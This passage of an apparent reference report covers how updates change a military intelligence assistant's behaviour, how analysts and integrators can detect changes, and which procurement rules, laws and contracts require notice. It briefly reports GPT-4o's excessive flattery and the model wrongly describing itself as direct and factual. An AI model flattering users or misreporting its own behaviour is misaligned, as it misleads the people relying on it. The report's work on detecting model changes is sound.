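Aviation is a poor model for AI in other ways. A board can list the manoeuvres a pilot has to perform, but nobody can list everything soldiers will ask a language model to do. Boeing knew about MCAS and could have described it fully, whereas an AI supplier may not know that its new model leaves out caveats the old one gave. A 737 variant stays in service for decades, while a military platform might get a new model every seven weeks. Any comparison table for AI would therefore have to be limited to a few named tasks and expire quickly.

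However, practice is much easier with AI. Pilots need an expensive simulator to practise failures safely, but an analyst can run old reports through the real assistant without endangering anyone.

### Matching the training to the update

The four steps in this table are a proposal based on differences training and the experiments on updates. They still need testing with military users.

| Training | When to use it | What the operator does | Before she works alone |
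|---|---|---|---|
| Read a card | One instruction is enough, and she can see when it applies | Reads what changed and what to do | Answers a question about it |
| Work through changed examples | She must recognise a new kind of mistake | Decides which of ten summaries to check, then reads the originals | Gets at least nine right |
| Supervised practice | Mistakes have no visible sign, or her routine changes | Works several shifts while a colleague checks her decisions | The colleague agrees that she is ready |
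| Requalification | A different company's model replaces the old one, or the system starts acting on its own | Learns the system as a newcomer would | Passes a test of the whole task, after the commander has approved the new use |

How to prepare people for a change depends on how easily they can recognise the resulting mistake, as well as how severe it is. A dangerous mistake with an obvious sign may need only a card, while a less serious one that's hard to recognise may take practice.

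For version B, the analysts should work through examples as well as read the card, because some doubtful reports contain neither of its triggers.

The evaluator could invent ten reports, five of which lose their caveat in B's summary. The other five should include some that B handles better than A did, so the analysts don't learn to distrust all of B's summaries. An analyst who opens every original would get only five right, as would one who opens none. Guessing each time would give about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. The exercise might take 20 minutes, and the analysts would see the answers immediately, which they rarely do at work.

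Supervised practice would make sense if testing had found nothing visible in the summary that was linked to the missing caveats. For a few nights, a colleague could open every original and show the analyst which of her decisions were wrong. If another company's model replaced Claude, people would need to requalify, because almost everything they have learned about Claude's mistakes might no longer apply.

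With an update every seven weeks, 20 minutes of examples per update adds up to about two and a half hours a year for each analyst. If requalification took a full day, it would add up to more than seven days a year for a single tool. A unit that can't spare that time should skip some updates rather than rely on a card alone.

Someone with nothing to gain from a shorter course should choose the step, and both new and experienced analysts should try the material first. After the MAX crashes, the FAA had to include airline pilots with different levels of experience in its training evaluations, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. In the brigade, the newest analyst might struggle because she doesn't know what a doubtful report looks like. The most experienced has more to unlearn and may be more confident she doesn't need the lesson. An analyst who arrives after the change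 needs ordinary training on B, since a list of differences from a system she has never used won't mean much to her.

Going back to version A is also a change. Analysts who have spent a month with B will have learned to trust it on ordinary reports, where A makes more mistakes. If the commander restores A, the analysts need a new card telling them to check more of those reports again.

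## How users can detect a change themselves

Suppose version B arrives on Tuesday and nobody sends the analysts a card. On Wednesday night, an analyst happens to open a patrol report and finds that its only source was unconfirmed, although the summary presents the tanks as fact. One case is weak evidence of a change, because version A also mishandled one in ten reports of this kind. But she can learn much more before her shift ends, even without technical access.

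### From a suspicion to a report

She can search the night's original reports for words such as "unconfirmed" and check whether each summary kept the doubt. With 50 reports a night, about five will express doubt, so this takes around 15 minutes. She shouldn't count the report that made her suspicious, since she is only checking because its summary went wrong. Three or more of five such summaries would lose their caveat on fewer than 1% of nights with version A, but on more than a quarter of nights with version B. Finding three or more is therefore strong evidence of a change, though finding fewer doesn't rule one out.

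Armed forces don't appear to have published a procedure for following up such a suspicion. This one is a proposal, based on what commercial services record:

| Step | Operator without technical access | Platform owner or integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Record the version and settings | Copies the input and the answer; notes the time, the model name on screen and any mode she chose | Saves the log entry, including the model that answered, the reasoning effort and the current prompt, filters and tools |
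| Consult the change log | Reads the cell's sheet of notices; asks whether anyone has replaced a guide in the document store | Checks the supplier's notices and the product's own change log |
| Rerun a check set | Runs a few old reports by hand, several times each, in new conversations | Runs the full set through the complete system |
| Compare with saved outputs | Reads the new summaries beside the old ones | Has someone mark both without knowing which is which |
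| Rule out changed inputs | Asks whether the reports, or her way of pasting them in, have changed | Compares the length, format and origin of recent and older inputs |
| Report | Sends the counts and an example to the duty desk; warns the next shift | Decides who else needs a warning; sends the supplier an example that reproduces the fault |

A user who suspects a change should record the details first because the evidence can disappear. Within days, the supplier may have fixed a fault or moved a model alias again. An empty change log doesn't prove that nothing has changed, since the supplier may not have noticed the problem yet.

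Users can rerun old reports to check whether the system has changed or only its inputs have. If the assistant always kept the caveat in a report from February and now drops it in seven of ten attempts, something in the system has changed. If it still keeps the caveat every time, the new reports may be different, perhaps because a new patrol leader mentions his doubts only in the last line.

The analyst should report the problem without waiting for proof, but she should include numbers. "Three of five doubtful sightings lost their caveat last night, compared with one of six last week" helps engineers much more than "it's been worse since Tuesday". Until someone answers, she can read the originals.

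### What version names and fingerprints reveal

A reply from a commercial API usually includes the name of the model that produced it. If the name differs from yesterday's, the integrator knows that something has changed. The same name doesn't rule out a change, because the supplier may have pointed an alias at a different model or changed a layer around the model. Replies from OpenAI's API also contain a code for why the answer ended, with a separate value for content that a filter removed. If that value suddenly appeared more often, the integrator would have reason to check the filters.

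OpenAI also created a code, the *system fingerprint*, to help developers detect changes behind a model's name. It identifies the configuration of the servers that run the model. Developers could use it with a *seed*, a number that makes the random draws repeatable. According to OpenAI, if the seed, settings and fingerprint match, the answers will "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, warns that even with a fixed seed, answers become less repeatable when a request allows more tokens. Exact comparison is therefore a poor test for a text as long as the morning summary.

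Fingerprints turned out to be hard to interpret. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer describes sending four requests to the model `gpt-3.5-turbo` and getting one fingerprint three times and another once. A different fingerprint can therefore mean only that the request went to a different group of servers. A dated version of the model returned the same two fingerprints, though that may only mean that the undated name was an alias for it. By October 2026, OpenAI had marked both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them.

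An integrator on an isolated network can use a better method because she holds the files. Each night, she can hash the weights, the system prompt and the document store, and compare the hashes with the previous night's. This would catch any edit, however small, but it can't show what effect the edit had.

### Why asking the model is unreliable

Users can ask the assistant whether it has changed, but its answer may be wrong. A BGR writer tried this with GPT-4o in April 2025, after a weekend of complaints about its flattery. The first answer was a denial that described the model as professional, polite and capable of being "direct and factual". The writer then told it to search the web, which quickly turned up the complaints. When the writer asked again, the answer was that excessive flattery was indeed a real problem.

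A model has no copy of its earlier version to compare itself with, and normally no record of what the supplier changed. It produces statements about itself as it does any other text, from its training, its instructions and the conversation so far, so a flattering version and a blunt one could both describe themselves as direct and factual.

The web search worked only because thousands of people had already noticed the change and written about it. A search would find nothing about caveats missing from one brigade's summaries, and an assistant on an isolated network can't search the web at all. The model's later agreement isn't good evidence either, because a flattering model would be especially likely to agree with a user who had just asked it to search for complaints.

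The writer couldn't be sure which version was answering, because the test seems to have taken place on the Monday, when OpenAI had already changed the system prompt and was starting to restore the old model.

A language model can still help compare an old summary with a new one, as in model diffing, because it is given both texts.

### Building a check set from real work

A *check set* is a fixed collection of prompts that a unit reruns to see whether behaviour has changed. The brigade could build one from old patrol reports, now that the analysts know what a good summary of each would contain. Every case needs a written rule, such as "the summary must make clear that the sighting is unconfirmed". Otherwise a different marker could produce a change in the score. The set should include:

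- ordinary reports in the formats that patrols actually use
- edge cases, such as a single doubtful source, a name with two spellings, two reports that contradict each other, or ten reports pasted in at once
- tests of refusals, both for requests the assistant should accept, such as summarising a captured document that mentions malware, and for requests outside its approved use
- past failures, added whenever someone catches a serious mistake.

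A borderline report that version A got wrong once may come out right on the next run by luck, which could be mistaken for an improvement. The evaluator should therefore run each new case several times on the current version and save all the outputs as the baseline. She should do the same for the whole set when the commander approves a version. Without saved outputs, there may be nothing to compare with once version A is gone.

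The tests also need to go through the product that the analysts use, because tests sent straight to the supplier's API will miss any change in the integrator's system prompt.

A check set loses its value if the model has learned the answers. A supplier might train the model on customers' conversations or published test cases, which would raise the score without making the model better at handling new reports. The unit should keep the set off public sites and use a service whose contract forbids training on the unit's data.

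Leaks can also happen inside the brigade. If the integrator adjusts her prompt until the assistant passes the check set, she may have fixed only those cases, so the evaluator should withhold perhaps half the cases from her. An assistant with memory could carry answers from one run to the next, and someone might accidentally save the marking rules in its document store.

The test cases will go out of date as the enemy renames units and patrols change their forms. The evaluator could replace a fifth of them every three months, since replacing them all at once would make the new score impossible to compare with the old one. She could run the new cases on the current version before she retires the old ones. She should keep some cases much longer, to catch slow drift in the layers around the model.

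### How many cases are enough

With too few cases, an unchanged score can be false reassurance. Suppose the old version makes errors at a rate of $p_1$ and the new one at $p_2$, with an average of $\bar p$. To have an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, the evaluator needs about this many cases for each version:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

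If errors rise from 5% to 15%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.01, so she needs about 140. Smaller changes need many more:

| Old error rate | New error rate | Cases per version (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 25% | 50 |
| 5% | 40% | 20 |
| 10% | 38% | 35 |

The bottom row shows the brigade's result for reports with a single unconfirmed source. The cell receives about 35 such reports a week, so an analyst who compares the week before the update with the week after has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change. A check set of 35 such reports would give the same chance in an afternoon. A random sample of 35 from all the cell's reports would include only three or four of this kind, too few to reveal the change.

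The cases have to be independent. Running 14 reports ten times each produces 140 summaries, but they mostly show how the assistant handles those 14 reports. Reports from three patrols describing the same tanks are also closer to one case than to three. The formula assumes that each version is tested on different cases. Users usually need fewer cases if they run the same ones on both versions and count the results that change.

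A perfect score on a small set isn't very informative either. A system with a 5% error rate has about a 4.6% chance of making no errors in 60 cases ($0.95^{60}$), so a perfect score on 60 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. If an analyst tries only ten old reports, a system with a 15% error rate has a 20% chance of getting them all right.

A weekly test at the 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed, so the evaluator should confirm each alarm on new cases before alerting anyone.

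### Detecting any change at all

Marking 140 summaries takes hours. Software can instead test whether a model's answers have changed, without judging whether they are right. The user needs only what the API returns, so researchers call this *black-box* testing.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two batches of data could have come from the same source. The user sends a fixed set of prompts and collects a batch of answers, then does the same later. The software measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token. If $k$ is the average similarity, the distance between the batches is:

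$$D = k_{\text{old,old}} + k_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,k_{\text{old,new}}$$

If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and $D$ is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the software can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random batches and recalculate $D$. If the shuffled batches rarely give a value that large, the model has probably changed.

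With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several known alterations, such as storing the weights less precisely to save money. A single run would therefore miss roughly one in four such changes.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed, but the researchers showed no provider the results before publication. The study compared services with a reference copy at one point in time, so it doesn't show how often services change. Coding problems and ordinary instructions exposed more differences than Wikipedia passages did, so a unit has good reason to test with its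 own kind of work.

Later methods are much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some APIs return as logarithms along with the answer. Detecting a fall in a word's probability from 90% to 88% by counting words would take nearly 4,000 answers per version, but the probabilities show it almost directly. The software sends the letter "x" every hour, asks for one token and compares the average log probabilities over time.

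At GPT-4.1 prices, this costs $0.14 a year for hourly checks, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. It was also better at telling altered models from unaltered ones. Given one of each, it would score the altered model higher 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the older test. (Guessing would give 50%.)

Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per service per year. They found none in 19 OpenAI services. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Nobody confirmed any of the changes, so the number of false alarms is unknown. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

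Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them, but an example in its documentation shows that GPT-6 Sol does, at least with reasoning switched off.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes from the model's answers alone. They use *border inputs*, short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest temperature, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a border input switches between two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing.

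Sampling more answers makes it less likely that chance variation will look like a change. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all begin with the same one 25% of the time, while ten answers will do so only 0.2% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues averaged results from three answers to each of five prompts. Hourly checks using this method cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In a 23-day trial with daily checks on 53 services, they counted a difference as a change only if it lasted at least four days. They detected eight changes, one of which matched an entry in Together AI's public change log. The provider had redirected users of one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Waiting four days reduces false alarms, but that would be a long delay for a brigade in action.

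The border-input method doesn't work if the API hides the model's reasoning, because the software can't see the first token. GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models of 2026, always reasons and doesn't allow a custom temperature, so neither of the cheapest methods suits it.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a more expensive method that needs neither log probabilities nor a low temperature. The monitor sends 800 short requests, compares the answers with a baseline and adds up the evidence from one round to the next. In hourly tests, it detected a new model version and a change of server software in the first round after each change, but needed 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In real use, it flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware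 suppliers after a machine failed. At another company, DeepInfra, almost every round set off an alarm. Such constant alarms don't help an integrator identify a particular change, but they are a reason to look for a more stable service.

A change in which tools an AI agent chooses may matter more than a change in its wording. A unit would probably care more if its agent began sending messages where it used to search the archive than if it began writing "large" instead of "big". *AgentProv* (2026) puts an agent in fixed situations and compares how often it picks each tool.

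A dishonest provider could defeat any of these methods. It could recognise the letter "x" as a monitoring request and keep answering it the old way. Real reports sent through the ordinary product would be harder for it to single out. *KBF* (2026) points out that it's also difficult to collect a stable history through a relay, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models.

More fundamentally, an alarm can show that something has changed without showing whether the change matters to the mission. In Gao and colleagues' coding test, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. A harmless switch of hardware could set off the same alarm as the arrival of version B, and neither alarm would show whether the caveats had changed. The software can also miss a serious change, such as one to the brigade's system prompt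 if it monitors the supplier's API directly.

When an alarm goes off, the integrator can rerun the check set that day. If the scores hold, she can record the change in the log without alerting the analysts. If results on the doubtful reports have got worse, she should warn the analysts before the next morning summary, even if she doesn't yet know the cause.

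## Laws, policies and contracts that require notice

An analyst shouldn't have to discover a change by counting missing caveats if the integrator knew weeks earlier that version B was coming. Several laws, policies and contract terms require someone to test or report changes to an AI system. Most of the reports go to an official who buys or approves the system, and the most detailed civilian rules don't cover military use.

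### US procurement rules

OMB, the White House's budget office, sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. Its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), asks agencies to "consider, where relevant" a contract term requiring suppliers to notify "relevant agency stakeholders" before adding AI enhancements, features or components. OMB doesn't specify how many days' notice suppliers must give, and each agency decides who the stakeholders are. An agency could name operators as stakeholders, or leave the term out.

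The memo is stricter about testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, using data that the supplier can't see and that resembles real use as closely as possible. OMB encourages agencies to make suppliers return to the previous version if a new one fails to meet performance standards. An agency that used all of these terms could discover version B's missing caveats and get version A back.

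However, the memo doesn't apply to the intelligence community or to AI bought as part of a national security system. Under US law, these systems include those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, but not routine administrative ones such as payroll. The memo could therefore cover an assistant that drafts the brigade's leave roster, but not one that writes its morning intelligence summary.

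The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has gone further. It issued a contract clause for large language models on September 28, 2026, after two drafts and two rounds of comments, and the clause took effect on October 19. The clause is a *class deviation*, a departure from GSA's own purchasing rules. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it is essentially policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. Contracting officers, who manage government contracts, may also add the clause to existing ones.

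The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, AI agents and document tools among the covered products. The clause would cover a military unit only if the unit's contract contained it, for example because the unit bought through GSA.

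The deadlines come from FedScoop and from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026):

| Event | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| Planned material change, such as adding or replacing a model | At least 30 calendar days before, in writing |
| The model's provider announces that it will retire the model | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
| A material change makes outputs more biased or less truthful, weakens guardrails or degrades performance | Within 7 calendar days |
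| The contractor learns that it has materially violated the clause | Within 72 hours |
| Security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

Replacing version A with version B would be a material change, so the contractor would have to give 30 days' notice. The seven-day rule is less certain to apply, because version B is more accurate on average and a contractor who looked only at the average could honestly conclude that performance had not degraded. The government could reply that the clause also requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have the model acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. A model that presents one villager's story as fact arguably fails to do that.

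Changes to the system prompt are more likely to fall outside the clause. An integrator who adds a line asking for shorter summaries hasn't replaced the model, and she may not know that the line made anything worse. Anthropic's tests at first missed the harm from the 100-word limit in Claude Code, so the company would have had nothing to report under the seven-day rule.

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), gave more detail about what a notice should contain. A contractor reporting a harmful change would have had to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it, and any new limitations or trade-offs. It would also have had to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major version replaced the old one, or 15 days before a minor version did. An agency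 negotiating its own contract could copy both provisions.

The final clause also requires a contractor to pass its duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, had argued for this over the summer, saying that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This limit makes sense for protecting data, but the company that trained a model usually knows the most about how its behaviour changed. On an isolated military network, that company may never handle the government's data, so the clause might not oblige it to tell the contractor anything. The contractor would still have to notify the government, but might not know what to report.

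According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause requires any system that searches documents or works through several steps to offer operators a summary of its recorded steps in the interface. The summary could help an analyst see which document an answer came from, but it wouldn't show that last week's version would have answered differently.

Congress has concentrated on security and assessment. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed on December 18, 2025, requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and governance within 180 days. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), section 1533 also calls for a team to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. The team was due to be in place by June 2026. Those procedures could naturally include comparing a model with its previous version, but a test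 standard doesn't by itself oblige anyone to send the results to a brigade.

### Military testing and weapons review

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, has the clearest military rule about changed software. The January 2023 edition requires further testing, as appropriate, for any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing. This includes a regression test, which repeats earlier tests on the new version to check that critical safety features haven't got worse. The directive also calls for training and procedures that help operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do.

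An assistant that summarises patrol reports isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it. The directive's approach would still suit the brigade, because under it a software change is a reason to test again and the operator's understanding is part of safe use. Because the directive is a policy, the department's leaders can change or waive it more easily than a statute. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered updates to the department's AI policy guidance, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

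The UK's JSP 936, published in November 2024, is broader because it covers AI throughout defence. It puts into practice the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. An analyst who thinks version B still marks doubtful sightings doesn't understand its output in that sense, so the principle implies that someone should tell her it no longer does, though it doesn't specify who or by when.

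Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers disagree about when changed software counts as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons covers weapons that have been modified in a way that alters their function. It also covers weapons that are modified after passing a review, without specifying that the change must alter their function. Read literally, the second category would require a new review for every software patch.

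People who favour a narrow reading argue that a legal review concerns the weapon's normal use and effects, so a state needs to repeat it only if an update could change the legal conclusion. Repeating the review for every patch would also overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work. Those who favour a broader reading argue that the software's behaviour is a large part of what the lawyers reviewed in an AI-enabled weapon. If an update changes how the system distinguishes an ambulance from a troop carrier, the old review may no longer apply, even if the engineers consider the update small. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to specify in advance which test results would require a new review.

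The brigade's assistant would probably not need an Article 36 review while it only summarises reports for an analyst. The case for a review would be stronger if its output went straight to a gun crew. Even then, Article 36 only requires the state to reach a legal conclusion, not to publish the review or tell soldiers what changed.

### Laws on civilian AI

The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing, the provider must give instructions for use to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations, and any changes the provider planned when the system was first assessed. The deployer must assign trained people to oversee the system. These duties had not yet taken effect in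 late 2026.

A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned switch to a model that made more errors on one group of job applicants might qualify. Providers have a reason to plan updates early, because a change they had planned and documented would not require a new assessment.

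California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The report must include details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. An integrator could use the report as an early sign of a new version. But the law doesn't define "substantially modified" or require a comparison with the previous version, and the risk assessments needn't cover a change such as a model leaving caveats out of the summaries it writes, because that isn't a catastrophic risk.

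### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medicine has the most developed system for approving AI changes before anyone makes them. A company that significantly changes a medical device in the United States normally needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would be slow for software that improves every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed companies to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. The process works like this:

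1. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining its software on images from a new type of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. This sets out which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will deliver the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and how the changes might affect one another.
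4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. When the company makes one of the listed changes, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again, but it has to keep records and update the device's labelling.
6. If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. Any change outside the plan may need a new submission.

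Congress also let the FDA require plans to include the labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, and notification if it doesn't work as intended under the plan. Guidance isn't binding, but a promise to inform users is much harder to ignore once it is in an authorised plan.

The brigade's pass mark could be the one suggested for its production contract, which is to keep the doubt in at least 85 of 100 summaries of doubtful reports. Version B, which kept it in 62, would fail, so the integrator would have to fix the prompt or ask the commander for an exception. A model that kept the doubt only 75% of the time would pass by luck about once in a hundred attempts.

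The approach has two weaknesses for generative AI. First, a device company usually controls how it retrains its software, but an integrator who rents a model can't say in advance what the supplier will change. The integrator's plan would have to rely on test results rather than a description of the change. Second, medical software tends to have a narrow purpose, whereas soldiers ask a chatbot to do too many things for anyone to write pass marks for them all. A plan would be practical only for a few important tasks.

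### From the contracting office to the operator

Suppose the brigade had bought its assistant under a contract with the GSA clause. Version B went into service on March 9, 2027, so the contractor would have had to notify the contracting officer by February 7, 30 days before the analysts first used version B. The contractor would have met this deadline even if the contracting officer had never forwarded the notice.

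Contracting officers need these notices to know whether the government is still getting what it paid for and whether a new supplier has joined the supply chain. But a contracting officer may manage dozens of contracts and may never have met the people who use the product. She can't tell from "model A will be replaced by model B" that an intelligence cell should start reading the original reports.

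| Instrument | Who has to tell whom | By when | Must it reach the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo | Supplier tells agency stakeholders, if the contract requires it | Before adding the feature | Only if the agency names operators |
| GSA clause | Contractor tells the government | From 30 days before a planned change to 7 days for a harmful one | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Armed forces train operators and commanders | No fixed date | Yes, through training, but only for weapons |
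| JSP 936 | No specific sender | No fixed date | Implied |
| Article 36 | Nobody; the state reviews the weapon | During development or before adoption | No |
| EU AI Act | Provider tells the deployer | With the system | Indirectly |
| SB 53 | Developer tells the public | By the day of release | No |
| FDA change plan | Manufacturer tells users, mainly through labelling | As the plan sets out | Usually |

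The FDA's approach comes closest to what the analysts need because medical device labelling is written for the device's users. Under the procurement rules, operators depend on an official to forward the notice.

### A clause that reaches the operator

These elements of a contract clause are this reference's own synthesis, and a lawyer would have to turn them into contract language:

1. **Changes covered.** The contractor reports any change it makes or learns of that is likely to alter the system's output on the tasks named in the contract. This includes changes to the model, system prompt, filters, routing, default settings, document search and tools. A better average score doesn't remove the duty.
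2. **Recipients.** The contractor sends the notice to the contracting officer and, at the same time, to a duty post for each unit that uses the system. The government keeps the list of posts up to date.
3. **Planned changes.** Notice arrives at least 14 days before the change.
4. **Faults and urgent repairs.** The contractor sends a warning within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect a fault, even if it doesn't know the cause. It can make an urgent repair immediately if it sends the notice at the same time.
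5. **Contents.** The notice describes the old and new behaviour on the named tasks, known losses, what nobody has tested, and how to restore the old version.
6. **Information from suppliers.** The contractor obtains the same information from the model's developer and host, whether or not they handle government data.
7. **Old version.** The previous version stays available for 30 days after the change unless it is unsafe to run.
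8. **Changes agreed in advance.** If a new version passes tests that both sides have already accepted, the notice can arrive on the day of the change.
9. **Good faith.** The government doesn't penalise the contractor for an early warning that turns out to be wrong.
10. **The government's part.** The duty post gives the notice to the commander and to operators on every shift, and confirms that it has done so.

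The second and tenth elements do most to close the gap. The contractor can't reach an analyst on a classified network, so it has to notify the government, which then has to forward the notice to the analyst.

The 14-day notice period is a compromise, because a 30-day notice sent on a model's release day would use up all of Hegseth's 30-day target. A 14-day notice leaves 16 days to find out what to put in it. If the contract also contains the GSA clause, the contractor would still have to tell the contracting officer about a replacement 30 days ahead, but could send the unit the details later.

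Hegseth ordered the department to put standard "any lawful use" language into all of its contracts for AI services within 180 days. The department could add terms requiring notice of behaviour changes in the same way.

### Objections from suppliers and advocates of speed

Suppliers worry about the amount of work. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked GSA in August for a phased introduction and lighter compliance burdens. Writing notices could take up a substantial share of a small integrator's time if its product runs on a commercial model that changes every few weeks. Limiting the duty to a few named tasks would reduce the work considerably, and one notice could serve every unit that uses the same product for the same task. The government should expect to pay for the work that remains.

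Some companies might decide not to sell to the government. Ross Nodurft, who heads the Alliance for Digital Innovation, said the final GSA clause had many improvements but that several areas "could hamper technology companies from participating", according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The industry is particularly concerned that the clause overrides suppliers' standard commercial terms, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains. A large developer might reasonably refuse to write special notices for one brigade, but it would find it harder to justify withholding test results it already has. The integrator can test the brigade's own tasks.

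A supplier can also object that it doesn't know how its model's behaviour has changed. That is often true, and no contract should require a company to predict every effect of new weights. The clause requires the contractor to disclose only what it knows and what nobody has tested. "We have replaced the model and have not tested it on intelligence reports" would be an acceptable notice, and it would be useful because the unit could then run its own check set before relying on the new version.

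Lawyers may advise a contractor to list as few faults as possible, since each one could become evidence in a dispute. The good-faith element is meant to reduce that concern, but it protects the contractor only from its customer, not from others who might sue.

People who want the armed forces to adopt AI faster could see a notice period as another barrier, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive it unless it was in a statute. Their objection is reasonable for repairs, because a unit shouldn't have to spend 14 days with a known fault while a notice period runs, so the clause lets urgent repairs go ahead immediately.

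Giving notice of planned updates is unlikely to slow the department down. Courtney reports that security approvals in all three services routinely take three to six months or longer, and the contractor could write the notice during that time. Agreeing on tests beforehand could even make updates faster, as it does for medical devices, because no one would have to debate again whether to install a version that passes.

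Hegseth argues that military AI is a race. Even if he is right, a new model gives a brigade an advantage only if its analysts know when to trust it, and a notice that arrives with the update does not delay the brigade.
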